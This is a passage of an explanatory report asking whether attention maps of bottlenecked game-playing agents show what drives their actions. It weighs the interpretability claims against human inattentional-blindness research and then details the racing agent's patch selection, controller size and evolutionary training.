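# Do an agent's attention maps show what drives its decisions? Attention bottlenecks and human inattentional blindness

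## What is an attention map supposed to tell us about an agent?

An attention map shows which regions of an image a neural network weighted heavily, or selected, while processing it. Researchers draw these maps for agents, meaning programs that act on what a camera or game screen shows, because they hope to learn why an agent acted as it did.

Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), for example, trained a small network to drive a red car round a randomly generated track in a simple racing game, as described in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*. At every step the network receives the current picture of the game and sets the steering, acceleration and brake. The researchers laid white squares over the parts of the picture that the network's attention step had picked, with whiter squares for higher importance. Most of the squares fell on the border of the road. As the car approached a turn,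 the squares moved to the turn before the car changed its heading. They also lay mostly on the left side, which makes sense because the car always runs counter-clockwise round a closed loop.

The natural conclusion is that the car steers by the edge of the road and that the grass doesn't affect its steering. Its designers, Tang and Ha (2020), say much the same in *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a post on Google's research blog. They write that looking at where the agent focuses "provides visual interpretability to its decision making process", and that it decides "solely on these patches, ignoring the rest". *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also lists interpretability among the general benefits of attention in agents that learn from images.

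Researchers draw the same inference about current systems. *Latent-WAM* (2026) describes a driving model whose maps concentrate on lane markings and drivable areas, while a version trained without geometric information spreads its attention over the background. The paper takes this contrast to suggest that the version without it encodes noise that interferes with planning. The version trained with geometric information scores higher on a driving benchmark, 89.3 against 88.3, which shows that the training helps. But the claim that it helps by drawing attention away from the background is an interpretation of the maps. In *WorldGuide*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about a model that controls robot arms. Its maps put little weight on wall tiles and countertops, which they take to demonstrate "strong immunity to visual distractor noise". However, immunity depends on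 what the robot would do if the background changed, and maps of the unchanged background cannot show that on their own.

*OGAM* (2026) aims to monitor a robot as it works by continuously tracking whether the model's attention is on the objects named in the instruction or on something else. Such a monitor is only as reliable as the link between attention and action. *OGAM* builds in part of that link because it weights attention by its effect on the predicted action before drawing the map, which most attention maps don't do.

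### Soft attention and the bottleneck

A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn its observations into actions. In the racing game, the whole network is the policy, and nobody can work out the rule by reading its few thousand learned numbers. Attention seems to offer a way to understand the rule because it produces a map that people can see.

The kind of attention at issue here is self-attention, in which the parts of an input are compared with one another. The racing agent first cuts the image into small squares, or patches. For every pair of patches it computes a score from their contents, using a comparison that it acquired in training. The scores can be any numbers, large or small, so a function called the softmax turns them into shares:

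$$\text{softmax}(x_i) = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_k e^{x_k}}$$

Suppose three patches have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Raising $e$ to each score gives about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each number by that total gives shares of roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The shares always sum to one. None is ever exactly zero, because $e$ raised to any power is positive.

What a map can mean depends on how the network uses the shares. In soft attention, the network mixes the contents of all the patches in proportion to their shares, so even a patch with a small share can affect the output. Suppose that each of the three patches holds a single number for brightness, and hold the shares fixed. If the brightness of the patch with a share of 0.09 rises by 50, the mixture shifts by 4.5. If the brightness of the patch with a share of 0.67 rises by 1, the mixture shifts by 0.67. A region with a low share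 on a soft map can therefore move the output more than one with a high share, depending on how much the contents of each change. In the review *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, Lindsay (2020) reports that people often claim interpretability as a benefit of attention, but warns that attention weights may not explain a model's behaviour as expected.

An attention bottleneck instead passes on only part of its input. The racing agent adds up the attention that each patch receives from all the patches, ranks the patches by this total, and keeps the top ten. Only information about those ten reaches the controller, a small recurrent network that picks the action. A recurrent network carries a memory from one step to the next. Lindsay calls the general idea hard attention, in which one location is processed further at the expense of all others.

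This is why a bottlenecked agent's map seems to be much better evidence than a soft map. One reason for caution is that the selection step takes the whole image as input, including the grass.

### What the designers took from psychology

Tang and colleagues modelled their bottleneck on inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a fully visible but unexpected thing while attending to another task. In the best-known demonstration, people watch a film and count the passes among players in white shirts, and about half don't notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene.

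The longer web version of *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* presents the agent as a simulation of inattentional blindness. The controller receives only a small fraction of the image, and the paper argues that the agent copes better with altered surroundings because it does "not see things" that could confuse it. The paper also cites Arien Mack and Irvin Rock, the psychologists who coined the term "inattentional blindness" and held that people do not consciously perceive the visual world without attending to it.

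The comparison relies on the premise that what goes unnoticed has no effect, which the gorilla film doesn't test. The film measures what people report afterwards, and some experiments suggest that unnoticed things still affect what people do.

### Four things that "attention" can mean

Psychologists complain about the word "attention", and Hommel, Chapman and colleagues (2019) even titled an article *No one knows what attention is*. The taxonomy *Attention* sorts existing definitions by whether they rely on outward behaviour, experience or mechanism. Reading an attention map requires distinguishing four things: where the eyes or the mechanism point, what gets selected for further processing, what the person reports, and what influences the action.

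In ordinary laboratory tasks, people can attend to a place without looking at it. Lindsay describes experiments in which participants keep their eyes on a central point while a cue shows where in the periphery to expect something. They do better when it appears in the cued place than when it appears elsewhere. Selection can also be partial. *Attention as a Unitary Concept* treats it as privileging some inputs at the expense of others, and allows that the others may only be weakened. The difference between soft attention and a bottleneck is thus an old one in psychology.

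People can also look directly at something and fail to report it. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, review a study in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The last set of scans contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the 24 missed it. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those who missed it had looked directly at it. Hults and colleagues therefore reject gaze as a measure of noticing and insist on asking people or recording an action that unambiguously shows they noticed. But *Blinded by the load* defines awareness as experience "accessible for report", which leaves open what happens to information that a person cannot report.

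A region influences a decision if changing the region would change the decision. Evidence of influence therefore has to come from comparing two cases, while gaze, selection and report can all be recorded in a single run.

The racing agent has counterparts for three of the four. Its attention weights correspond to pointing, its ten patches correspond to selection, and influence means the same for a network as for a person. The agent makes no report, but people who look at the white squares tend to treat them as a report of what it based its decisions on.

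Some recent work distinguishes attention from influence. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of robot-control models, covers up image regions to test whether the object to be grasped is a causal anchor for the action "rather than merely an attended region". It runs the same test on the gripper, the robot's body and the background, and interprets each drop in performance according to which region was covered and what replaced it. The replacement matters because it also changes the image, and the robot may fail because of that change.

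### Three claims that a map might support

To say that an attention map shows what drives an agent's decisions can mean any of three things, each of which asks more of the map:

1. The map shows which regions the attention step selected. (Selection)
2. Nothing outside the map influenced the action. (Completeness)
3. Everything on the map influenced the action. (Relevance)

The selection claim is only about the attention step. For a bottlenecked agent, we can check it in the code by confirming that the squares in the picture are the patches whose details went to the controller. The claim hardly applies to soft attention, which leaves nothing out.

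Completeness and relevance are both claims about the action, and either can be false while the other is true. If a different shade of grass would have made the car turn differently, completeness is false, even if every white square mattered. Relevance is false if the controller has learned to ignore its tenth patch, even if nothing outside the squares affected the action. Completeness is probably what most people want from a map. For example, someone who asks whether a car might swerve at a roadside advertisement is asking about parts of the scene that the map leaves dark.

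A second game shows why relevance needs separate evidence. Tang and colleagues also trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a version of the shooting game *Doom*. Its map marked the fireballs, but also the panel at the bottom of the screen, especially the portrait at its center, which has no obvious bearing on survival. The researchers suspect that the controller uses these fixed points as anchors for estimating its distance from the fireballs. That may well be right, but some of those patches may also do nothing, and the map would look the same.

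### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the system relied on, and plausible if it looks right to people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw this distinction for language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and it applies directly to attention maps over images.

They illustrate it with an invented system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. The system highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking explanations more, and they make better decisions with the system than without it. The explanations are useful and often plausible, but they are entirely unfaithful, because the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reaches its answers. This could be dangerous in a courtroom,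 where a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, may rely on reasons that the model never used.

Much of the evidence for the racing map shows that it is plausible. Tang and colleagues correctly observe that most of the patches are consistent with human intuition. But Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also argue that any claim that a model is interpretable by design should be tested by the same standards as explanations added afterwards. That would include the claim that this agent is "self-interpretable".

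They also describe how such tests work. A heat map ranks parts of the input by how much they matter. To test relevance, one can erase the highest-ranked parts and expect the decision to change. To test completeness, one can erase the lowest-ranked parts and expect the decision to stay the same. Both tests assume that each part contributes independently of the others, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg state but do not endorse. It would fail if two neighbouring squares on the road edge carried the same information, because erasing either one alone would change nothing, while erasing both would send the car off the track.

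Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, since any explanation simplifies. They ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than expecting a plain yes or no. There is still no agreed way to measure the degree of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions vary across tasks and models.

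Testing the completeness and relevance claims for the racing agent therefore requires changing something and seeing whether its action changes. The sections below cover those tests, beginning with people, whose failure to notice a gorilla inspired the agent's designers.

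## Do things people fail to notice still affect what they do?

Psychologists produce inattentional blindness in two main ways. In one, Mack and Rock flashed a cross on a screen for a fraction of a second and asked people which of its arms was longer. After a few rounds, another shape appeared with the cross without warning, and the experimenters asked whether people had noticed anything else. Hults and colleagues report that between 25% and 75% of participants typically miss the extra shape.

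In the other design, the unexpected thing stays in view for several seconds, as in the gorilla film by Simons and Chabris. Most recent studies of this kind replace the basketball players with black and white shapes that bounce around a computer screen, while participants count how often the shapes of one colour bounce. In one such study, about 30% missed an unexpected red cross. What people miss depends partly on what they are looking for. Those who tracked black shapes noticed a dark grey object more often than a light grey one, while those who tracked white shapes noticed the light grey one more often.

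People also miss things that matter. In a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees and a third of experienced officers didn't notice a gun on the dashboard. In another study, 83% of radiologists missed an image of a gorilla in lung scans.

In both designs, participants start to watch for something odd once they have heard the question, so each person can usually provide only one critical trial. The result also depends on how the researcher asks. *Implicit Processing During Inattentional Blindness*, a 2020 review by de Pontes Nobre, Mueller de Melo and colleagues, found that on average 57% of people counted as aware when researchers asked only whether they had noticed anything extra, and 37% when they also had to identify what they had noticed.

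### Looking without noticing

Eye movements are a poor guide to what people notice. The radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it. De Pontes Nobre and colleagues review two other studies with conflicting results on how closely eye movements and noticing are linked. Beanland and Pammer found that people who noticed the unexpected object and people who missed it were equally likely to move their eyes towards it. Richards and colleagues found that people who missed the object looked at it less often and later, although some did seem to look at it.

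In a third study, by Wiemer and colleagues, the unexpected object was either a spider or a flower. People reported the two equally often, but they looked at the spider more often and had a stronger skin response to it, a sign of arousal.

### Dots, words and digits

In 1997 Moore and Egeth varied something people didn't notice, to test whether it influenced their judgments. Participants judged which of two lines was longer, against a background of dots. On some trials the dots formed the pattern that produces the Ponzo or the Müller-Lyer illusion. In the Ponzo illusion, two slanted lines converge, and a line near the narrow end looks longer than an equal line near the wide end. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, small fins at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter, depending on which way they point. Participants misjudged equal lines as the illusions predict, even though they hadn't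 noticed that the dots formed a pattern.

Mack and Rock made a bolder claim, about meaning. In their experiments, the unexpected thing was a word. Afterwards, participants saw the first few letters of a word and completed it however they liked. People who hadn't noticed the unexpected word were still more likely than usual to choose it.

Wood and Simons (2019), in *Processing without noticing in inattentional blindness*, repeated both experiments online with 260 and 448 people. Their study was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before they collected the data. They found the effect of the dots again, but not the effect of the words.

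The dot effect was also about as large as before. De Pontes Nobre and colleagues express it as a correlation, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the maximum), and get 0.68 for the replication and 0.70 for the original. The failure to find an effect with words is harder to interpret, because Wood and Simons used very rare words, which may have weakened the effect, and didn't measure how often people would have chosen those words anyway. Still, a large study with a plan fixed in advance found no effect, so the claim that people absorb the meaning of a word they fail to notice remains in doubt.

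In the dot experiment, people may have paid some attention to the dots, because the dots surrounded the lines they were judging. Lamy and colleagues gave the lines a different colour from the dots so that people would be less likely to attend to both as one group. The illusion persisted but became weaker, which may mean that attention had spread from the lines to the dots in the original version. The dot experiment therefore shows that a pattern people don't report can bias a judgement, but it is less clear that the pattern was entirely unattended.

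Pugnaghi, Memmert and Kreitz (2020), in *Loads of unconscious processing*, placed the unnoticed material further from the task. A number appeared near the edge of the display, and participants pressed one key if it was below five and another if it was above. A block of 119 letters, all X, Y or W, filled the middle and had nothing to do with the task. When the number appeared, half of these letters turned into digits. The digits corresponded to the same key as the number on half of the trials and to the other key on the rest. After 160 trials, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything in the block besides the three letters, and excluded everyone who reported seeing digits.

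This tests influence directly, because each person did the same task with two versions of the thing they failed to notice. Among the 65 people in the first experiment, responses took between 535 and 645 milliseconds. Conflicting digits slowed responses by 8 to 9 milliseconds and caused slightly more errors.

The second experiment, with 102 people, more closely followed an earlier study by Schnuerch and colleagues, which had found the same kind of slowing. Conflicting digits did not slow responses this time, but they reduced accuracy by about 0.4 correct answers out of 40, or one percentage point. This difference was only barely statistically significant. The result surprised Pugnaghi and colleagues because response times are generally the more sensitive measure, and they had treated accuracy as exploratory in the first experiment. Chance is a more plausible explanation when an effect appears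 in only one of two measures. The experiments suggest that unnoticed digits have a small influence, but they don't firmly establish it.

Other results are mixed. Most and colleagues combined seven of their bounce-counting experiments and found that people who missed an unexpected object counted less accurately on the trial in which it crossed the screen. Counting didn't get worse in a control experiment without such an object. People normally respond faster when an irrelevant shape appears on the same side as the correct key, but two studies found no such effect for unattended shapes. Both studies had fewer than 30 participants, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

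### What happens when the studies are pooled

The published version of the meta-analysis *Implicit processing during inattentional blindness* (2020) combines the results of 59 experiments and concludes that people can process things they neither attend to nor notice. The accepted manuscript, which covers 51 experiments, gives an average effect of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.45.

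That average is probably too high. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and small studies find large effects by chance more often than large ones do, which pushes the published average up. De Pontes Nobre and colleagues found the lopsided pattern that this would produce. They estimated that 26 results were missing, and when they filled them in, the average fell to 0.18. In the manuscript's discussion, however, they report finding no evidence of publication bias, which contradicts this analysis.

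The measured effect also depends on which participants researchers include. Some experiments establish that a group as a whole reports the unexpected thing no more often than chance, then measure the effect in everyone, including the few who noticed. The average effect was 0.49 in these experiments, compared with 0.24 in experiments that measured it only in people who hadn't noticed. Some of the apparent influence of unnoticed things may therefore come from people who noticed them.

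A 2022 reanalysis applied further corrections for publication bias, found the data consistent with no overall effect, and called for large preregistered experiments. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues cite that call in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) as one reason for their own study.

Some effects in the pool could be real even though the average is near zero, because the pool mixes illusions, word completion and several other tasks that may work differently. Publication bias also can't explain why the dot illusion reappeared in a registered replication. But given the reanalysis, the number of positive results is weak evidence, and most of them need a replication of the same quality before anyone should rely on them.

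### Separating what people see from what they say

All of these studies depend on identifying people who didn't notice, mostly by asking them. Someone who answers "no" may have seen nothing, or may have seen something faint and decided not to mention it, perhaps because they doubted it was unusual or feared that a "yes" would suggest they hadn't been concentrating on the task.

Signal detection theory is a standard way to separate these possibilities. It assumes that on every trial a person has some internal evidence that something extra was there, even when nothing appeared, because perception is noisy. The person says "yes" if the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. A cautious person sets a high criterion and says "no" to many things they partly saw.

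To estimate both sensitivity and caution, researchers need two rates. The hit rate $H$ is the share of people who say "yes" when something appeared. The false-alarm rate $FA$ is the share who say "yes" when nothing did. Studies of inattentional blindness had not used the false-alarm rate in this way, because they rarely put the question to people who had seen nothing unusual. Nartker and colleagues did. From the two rates they calculated

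$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(FA)]$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. Sensitivity, $d'$, is zero for someone who cannot tell the two cases apart and grows as they get better at it. Bias, $c$, is zero for a neutral criterion and positive for a cautious one.

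In their largest experiment, 71% of the people for whom an extra shape crossed the screen said that they had noticed something. So did 7.3% of those for whom nothing appeared, after a small standard correction. Since $z(0.71) \approx 0.55$ and $z(0.073) \approx -1.45$,

$$d' \approx 0.55 + 1.45 = 2.0, \qquad c \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.55 - 1.45) = 0.45$$

People were thus good at telling whether something had appeared, but cautious about saying so. On this model, if they had the same sensitivity but no bias towards either answer, about 84% would have said "yes" when the shape appeared, and about 16% when it didn't. The share counted as inattentionally blind would then fall from 29% to about 16%.

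The model assumes that the evidence varies by the same amount whether or not something appeared. Nartker and colleagues tried other assumptions, and $c$ stayed at about 0.44. However, the $d'$ of 2.0 covers everyone in the experiment, most of whom noticed the shape, so a different test is needed to find out what non-noticers saw.

### Asking non-noticers to guess

Researchers can test this by telling non-noticers that something appeared, or may have, and making them guess what it was like. With two options, people who saw nothing should be right half the time. Nartker and colleagues ran this test in five experiments. They report a total of more than 25,000 participants, of whom about 19,000 remained in the analysis after exclusions.

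The first experiment used the cross task. On the fourth trial, a red vertical line appeared with the cross for 200 milliseconds, near the left or right edge of the display. Of 374 people, 107 said they hadn't noticed anything unusual. The researchers then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on, and 68 (63.6%) got it right.

Percentages can mislead if people prefer one answer, so the researchers also calculated $d'$. They counted a "left" answer as a hit when the line was on the left and as a false alarm when it was on the right. The rates were 72.6% and 45.5%, and their $z$ values differ by about 0.71. Choosing between two places is easier in theory than judging one, because the person can compare them, so the researchers divided the difference by $\sqrt{2}$ and got 0.51. The 95% confidence interval, 0.16 to 0.85, excludes zero but is wide.

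The appendix to *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* reports how non-noticers performed in all five experiments, as raw counts. Guessing would give 50% correct in each.

| Experiment | Unexpected thing | Non-noticers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red line, 0.2 seconds | 107 | Side 63.6% |
| 2 | Red or blue line, 0.2 seconds | 234 | Colour 58.5% |
| 3 | Red line, 0.2 seconds | 1,634 | Side 55.8% |
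| 4 | Black or white moving shape, 5 seconds | 560 | Colour 65.4%, shape 54.1%, side 52.0% |
| 5 | Orange or green moving shape, 5 seconds | 2,339 | Colour 52.5%, shape 54.5%, side 50.6% |

The 63.6% figure comes from the smallest sample. The third experiment used the same line and question but had fifteen times as many non-noticers, 55.8% of whom answered correctly. That is still clearly better than guessing, and it is probably closer to the true size of the effect.

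The fourth and fifth experiments used the bounce-counting task. Participants counted how often squares of one colour hit the edges of a rectangle, about 28 times in 17 seconds, while a circle or triangle crossed the display for 5 seconds. In the fourth experiment, 57% missed the shape. These non-noticers did well when guessing its colour, with a $d'$ of 0.82, but that number is inflated because people who tracked black squares were much more likely to notice a black shape than a white one. A non-noticer who had tracked black could therefore reason that any shape they had missed was probably white. Most people who were shown no shape also guessed the colour opposite to the one they had tracked.

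The fifth experiment removed this clue by making the shapes orange or green and having everyone track white squares. The $d'$ for colour dropped to 0.12, while the $d'$ for shape stayed about the same, at 0.23. Both are reliably above zero, mainly because the sample is so large.

In both experiments, non-noticers couldn't say which side of the display the shape had been on. The $d'$ for location was 0.07 in the fourth experiment and 0.03 in the fifth, neither reliably different from zero. The researchers point out that everything on the display was constantly moving, and they had not predicted success on this question. Even so, people who miss a moving object for 5 seconds seem to retain a trace of what it looked like, but little or nothing about where it was.

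The fifth experiment also doesn't fit well with the idea that non-noticers are merely cautious. If nearly half of them would report noticing under a neutral criterion, one might expect them to score higher than 52.5% on colour and 54.5% on shape. Perhaps people can sense that something extra was there without knowing what it looked like, or the simple model may overstate how cautious they were.

### How large is the effect?

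A reviewer of *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* argues that non-noticers' sensitivity is modest and that most of them were blind to the object. In the first experiment, 39 non-noticers chose the wrong side. If they were guessing, then about 39 others guessed correctly, which leaves 29 who knew the answer. Counting those 29 as noticers lowers the rate of inattentional blindness from 28.6% to 20.9%. The same calculation lowers the rate by less than 5 percentage points in the other experiments, leaving aside the inflated colour question.

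Nartker and colleagues reject the calculation because it sorts people into those who saw the object and those who didn't, whereas they think seeing comes in degrees. Someone with faint evidence of a line on the left can still choose the right side if random noise there is stronger, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the person saw nothing.

Their data can't settle this, because each person contributed only one critical trial. To calculate $d'$, the researchers pooled everyone's answers as if they came from a single observer, whom they call a "super subject". If 63.6% of a group answer correctly, everyone may have seen the line faintly, or 27% may have seen it well while the other 73% saw nothing and guessed. The super subject would have much the same $d'$ in both cases. Pooling also assumes that everyone uses a similar criterion. The researchers argue that differences in criterion would,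 if anything, make their estimates too low, so this assumption is less of a worry than not knowing how much each person saw.

In the third experiment, 204 non-noticers said they were highly confident that they had noticed nothing, yet 56.4% of them chose the correct side ($d'$ = 0.34). If even these people had some information, it is harder to argue that a few hesitant participants produced the whole effect.

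The reviewer is not convinced, because 18 of the 204 people who were sure they had seen nothing were also highly confident about which side the line had been on, and 14 of those 18 were right. To the reviewer, this looks as if they misunderstood the scale. The researchers reply that the two answers are consistent, since a doctor can be confident that there is no tumour and also confident that, if there is one, it is benign. They add that only 28 of the 2,677 people who were sure they had noticed the line gave the lowest confidence rating for its side, so misreadings of the scale must be rare.

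The result depends heavily on those 18 people. Without them, 101 of the remaining 186 were right, or 54%, which a group of that size could easily reach by guessing. The next most confident group, with 601 people, got 49.4% right. People who were unsure of their "no" were right more often, 59 to 66% of the time. The evidence for hidden sensitivity is therefore good among hesitant non-noticers, but weak among those who were confident.

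The reviewers also object that the experiments had no final trial in which people looked only for the unexpected object, so nobody knows how many would have missed it even with full attention. The researchers respond that a bright shape on the screen for 5 seconds is hard to miss if you are looking for it. That seems right for the moving shapes but less certain for a thin line that appears for a fifth of a second.

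A second reviewer objects that many earlier studies asked people more than one question, and in some cases told them exactly what had happened, before classifying them as blind. Nartker and colleagues answer that most of the extra questions were also yes-or-no. People who have already said "no" may be reluctant to change their answer, so asking again doesn't remove their caution about saying "yes".

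### Unconscious, faint or forgotten

There are at least three explanations for why people can know something about an object they say they didn't notice.

People may unconsciously process things they fail to notice. Some people with damage to the visual areas of the brain deny seeing objects in part of their visual field, yet guess correctly where the objects are, a condition known as blindsight. Inattentional blindness might be a mild and temporary version of this. Pugnaghi and colleagues similarly suggest that people processed the digits in their study without being able to report them, but say they cannot yet tell what kind of processing this is.

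People may instead have been faintly aware of the object and failed to report it. Nartker and colleagues prefer this explanation, which fits both the cautious criterion and the fact that hesitant non-noticers did better than confident ones. They argue that when healthy people deliberately and correctly answer a question about an object, one should assume they were aware of it unless there is a good reason not to. They call this claim tentative and secondary to the finding that people have the information. The second reviewer thinks the results could equally come from unconscious perception, since people who see a very brief, masked image also say they are guessing and still beat chance.

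The last possibility is that people saw the object clearly but forgot it before anyone asked, which psychologists call inattentional amnesia. This is difficult to test, because asking about the object sooner draws attention to it. The Psychonomic Society's *wide awake and seeing nothing* describes how Ward and Scholl addressed this with experiments in which the same people repeatedly missed an unexpected event, even though the researchers asked after each one what they had noticed. People who know a question is coming have a strong reason to remember, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation for those misses. Pugnaghi and colleagues cite further evidence against forgetting from an older experiment, in which stopping the film and asking immediately didn't increase the number of people who noticed. Forgetting may still play some part. Non-noticers couldn't have named a shape or colour they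 had completely forgotten, but they may have forgotten some of what they saw.

These three explanations matter a great deal for theories of consciousness, but less for judging whether people's reports reliably show what they took in. Under all three, at least some people who say they noticed nothing took in more than they report.

### Having information and acting on it

Nartker and colleagues asked people about the red line after it had gone, but didn't test whether the line changed anyone's judgement of the cross. Someone could retain a faint trace of the line and use it to answer a direct question, yet judge the cross exactly as they would have without it.

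The best human evidence therefore supports a gap between what people report noticing and what they are sensitive to. It comes from preregistered studies with very large samples, which found sensitivity to side, colour and shape. The effects are small, though, and the moving shapes gave no information about location. Evidence for the stronger claim, that unattended things drive behaviour, is much more mixed. The dot illusion is the strongest case because it changed people's judgements and was reproduced in a registered replication, but the dots lay close to the lines that people were attending to. The digits had small effects that differed between experiments, and the word effect did not replicate.

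The racing agent's designers took from psychology the idea that unnoticed things have no effect, but even the narrower finding undermines it. To test that idea with the gorilla film, a researcher would have to change the gorilla and check whether people's counts of the passes stayed the same.

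## How does a bottlenecked agent turn an image into an action?

The racing agent consists of an attention step that picks ten patches of the image and a controller that chooses the action. In each frame, the attention step passes only twenty numbers to the controller. Tang and colleagues describe every operation that produces those numbers, so we know exactly what the controller receives. The agent that plays *Doom* has the same design and settings.

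### From pixels to votes

The agent first shrinks the game picture to 96 by 96 pixels and divides every colour value by 255, so that it lies between 0 and 1. It then slides a window of 7 by 7 pixels over the picture, four pixels at a time. The number of positions along each side is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{96-7}{4} \right\rfloor + 1 = 23$$

which gives 23 × 23 = 529 patches. Neighbouring patches overlap by three pixels. Each patch has 49 pixels with three colour values each, or 147 numbers.

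The attention step multiplies these 147 numbers by two tables of learned weights, $W_k$ and $W_q$. This reduces each patch to two lists of four numbers, called its key and its query. If $X$ is the table of all patches, with one patch per row, the attention matrix is

$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(XW_k)(XW_q)^{\mathsf{T}}}{\sqrt{d_{in}}}\right), \qquad d_{in} = 147$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ measures how well the key of patch $i$ matches the query of patch $j$. Dividing by $\sqrt{147}$, about 12, keeps the entries from becoming too large. The softmax then turns each row into shares that add up to one.

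Tang and colleagues interpret each row as a ballot. Every patch has one vote, which it splits among all 529 patches, including itself. The sum of a column is the total that one patch receives, which is its patch importance. With three patches, the matrix might look like this:

| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Vote of B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
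| Vote of C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Patch importance | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

If the agent could keep only one patch, it would keep B. In the real agent the importances add up to 529, so the average patch has an importance of 1. The agent uses the importances only to rank the patches and skips the mixing that soft attention would do next.

The designers also left out positional encoding, which normally gives an attention step the location of each patch, so two patches with identical pixels get the same importance wherever they are in the picture. The attention step has no memory and receives nothing back from the controller, so the same frame always produces the same ten patches, whatever the car has just done.

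### Twenty numbers per frame

The ten selected patches together cover at most about 5% of the picture. The agent gives the controller some feature of each one. Tang and colleagues mention several options, including a histogram of the patch's colours and the output of a small image-processing network. They chose the simplest, the row and column of the patch's centre, scaled between 0 and 1.

Ten patches with two coordinates each make twenty numbers. The controller never receives the contents of any patch, selected or not. It doesn't receive the importance scores either, although the map displays them as shades of white.

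The size of the network confirms this. The controller is an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, with 16 units. An LSTM has four sets of weights. Each set connects the inputs to the 16 units and the units' previous outputs back to the units, and in the usual software it also adds two constants per unit. With 20 inputs, that makes

$$4 \times (20 \times 16 + 16 \times 16 + 16 + 16) = 2{,}432$$

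A final layer turns the 16 outputs into three action values, using 16 × 3 + 3 = 51 weights. This brings the controller's total to 2,483 weights, the number Tang and colleagues report. If the controller received the pixels of the ten patches, it would have 1,470 inputs, and the LSTM alone would need 95,232 weights. Adding one more number per patch to the controller's input would add 640 weights.

The key and query tables each have 147 × 4 + 4 = 592 weights, including four constants, so the whole agent has 592 + 592 + 2,483 = 3,667 weights. A programmer with the username kachayev rebuilt the agent from the paper, and the network description printed in *car-racing-attention-agent* also shows a total of 3,667 weights and an LSTM with 20 inputs.

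Tang and colleagues were surprised that a car could steer by coordinates alone. They attribute this to the attention step and the controller developing together as one system. If the attention step reliably picks road edges, the controller can treat any coordinates it receives as the position of a road edge, without receiving any pixels. The controller gets information about the contents of the scene only through which patches are chosen, called encoding by selection in this report.

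The bottleneck is stricter than its name suggests, because the controller receives only the positions of the selected patches. This also complicates the phrase "decides on these patches", since the controller bases its action on a list of positions and the whole image helps determine that list.

### Training without gradients

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. For each weight, the training program calculates how a tiny change would affect the result, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that improves the result. This requires the result to change smoothly with the weights.

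Top-K selection breaks that requirement. Suppose the tenth patch has an importance of 3.10 and the eleventh 3.05. A tiny change to a key weight might raise the tenth to 3.11. The agent still selects the same ten patches in the same order, so the controller receives the same coordinates and takes the same action. A slightly larger change might lift the eleventh patch above the tenth, and one pair of coordinates jumps to another part of the screen. The result is constant except at these jumps, so its gradient with respect to the attention weights is zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent can't improve them.

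In *Differentiable Patch Selection for Image Recognition*, Cordonnier, Mahendran and colleagues (2021) built a form of top-K selection that gradient methods can train. Tang and colleagues instead trained without gradients, partly so they could use other features that gradients can't handle.

The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES, trains the agent. The algorithm draws 256 candidate agents, each a complete set of 3,667 weights, from a bell-shaped distribution around its current best guess. Each candidate plays 16 rounds of the racing game, or 5 of the *Doom* game, and its average score is its fitness. The algorithm then moves the centre of the distribution towards the better candidates and draws again. It also tracks which weights tend to do well when they change together, and widens or narrows the search accordingly.

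CMA-ES needs a table with a row and a column for every weight. For this agent the table has about 13 million entries, which is manageable. For a network with 4.7 million weights it would have about 22 trillion, so researchers rarely use CMA-ES on agents that work from images. Even for this agent, the search takes a lot of computation. *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (Pinto and Tavares, 2025) puts the original training at 2,000 generations, which comes to about 8 million drives.

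CMA-ES selects agents only by game score, regardless of whether their maps are readable or their controllers use all ten positions. If the map turns out to be informative, that is a by-product of selecting for score under the bottleneck.

In a reproduction, kachayev tested how the controller and the attention step depend on each other. With the original controller frozen, evolution found new attention weights that scored 903 within 20 generations. With the original attention frozen, a new controller had reached only 888 after 179 generations and seemed to be stuck. In a further trial, kachayev kept the original controller and cut the attention step to 588 weights, and the best candidate in the first generation scored 736. These are the best scores in each generation of training, so they somewhat overstate the agents' performance. The results suggest that finding a usable way to pick patches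 is easy in this game once a good controller exists, presumably because the road, the grass and the kerbs have such different colours. It is unknown whether the new attention weights picked the same patches as the old ones.

### How well the agent plays

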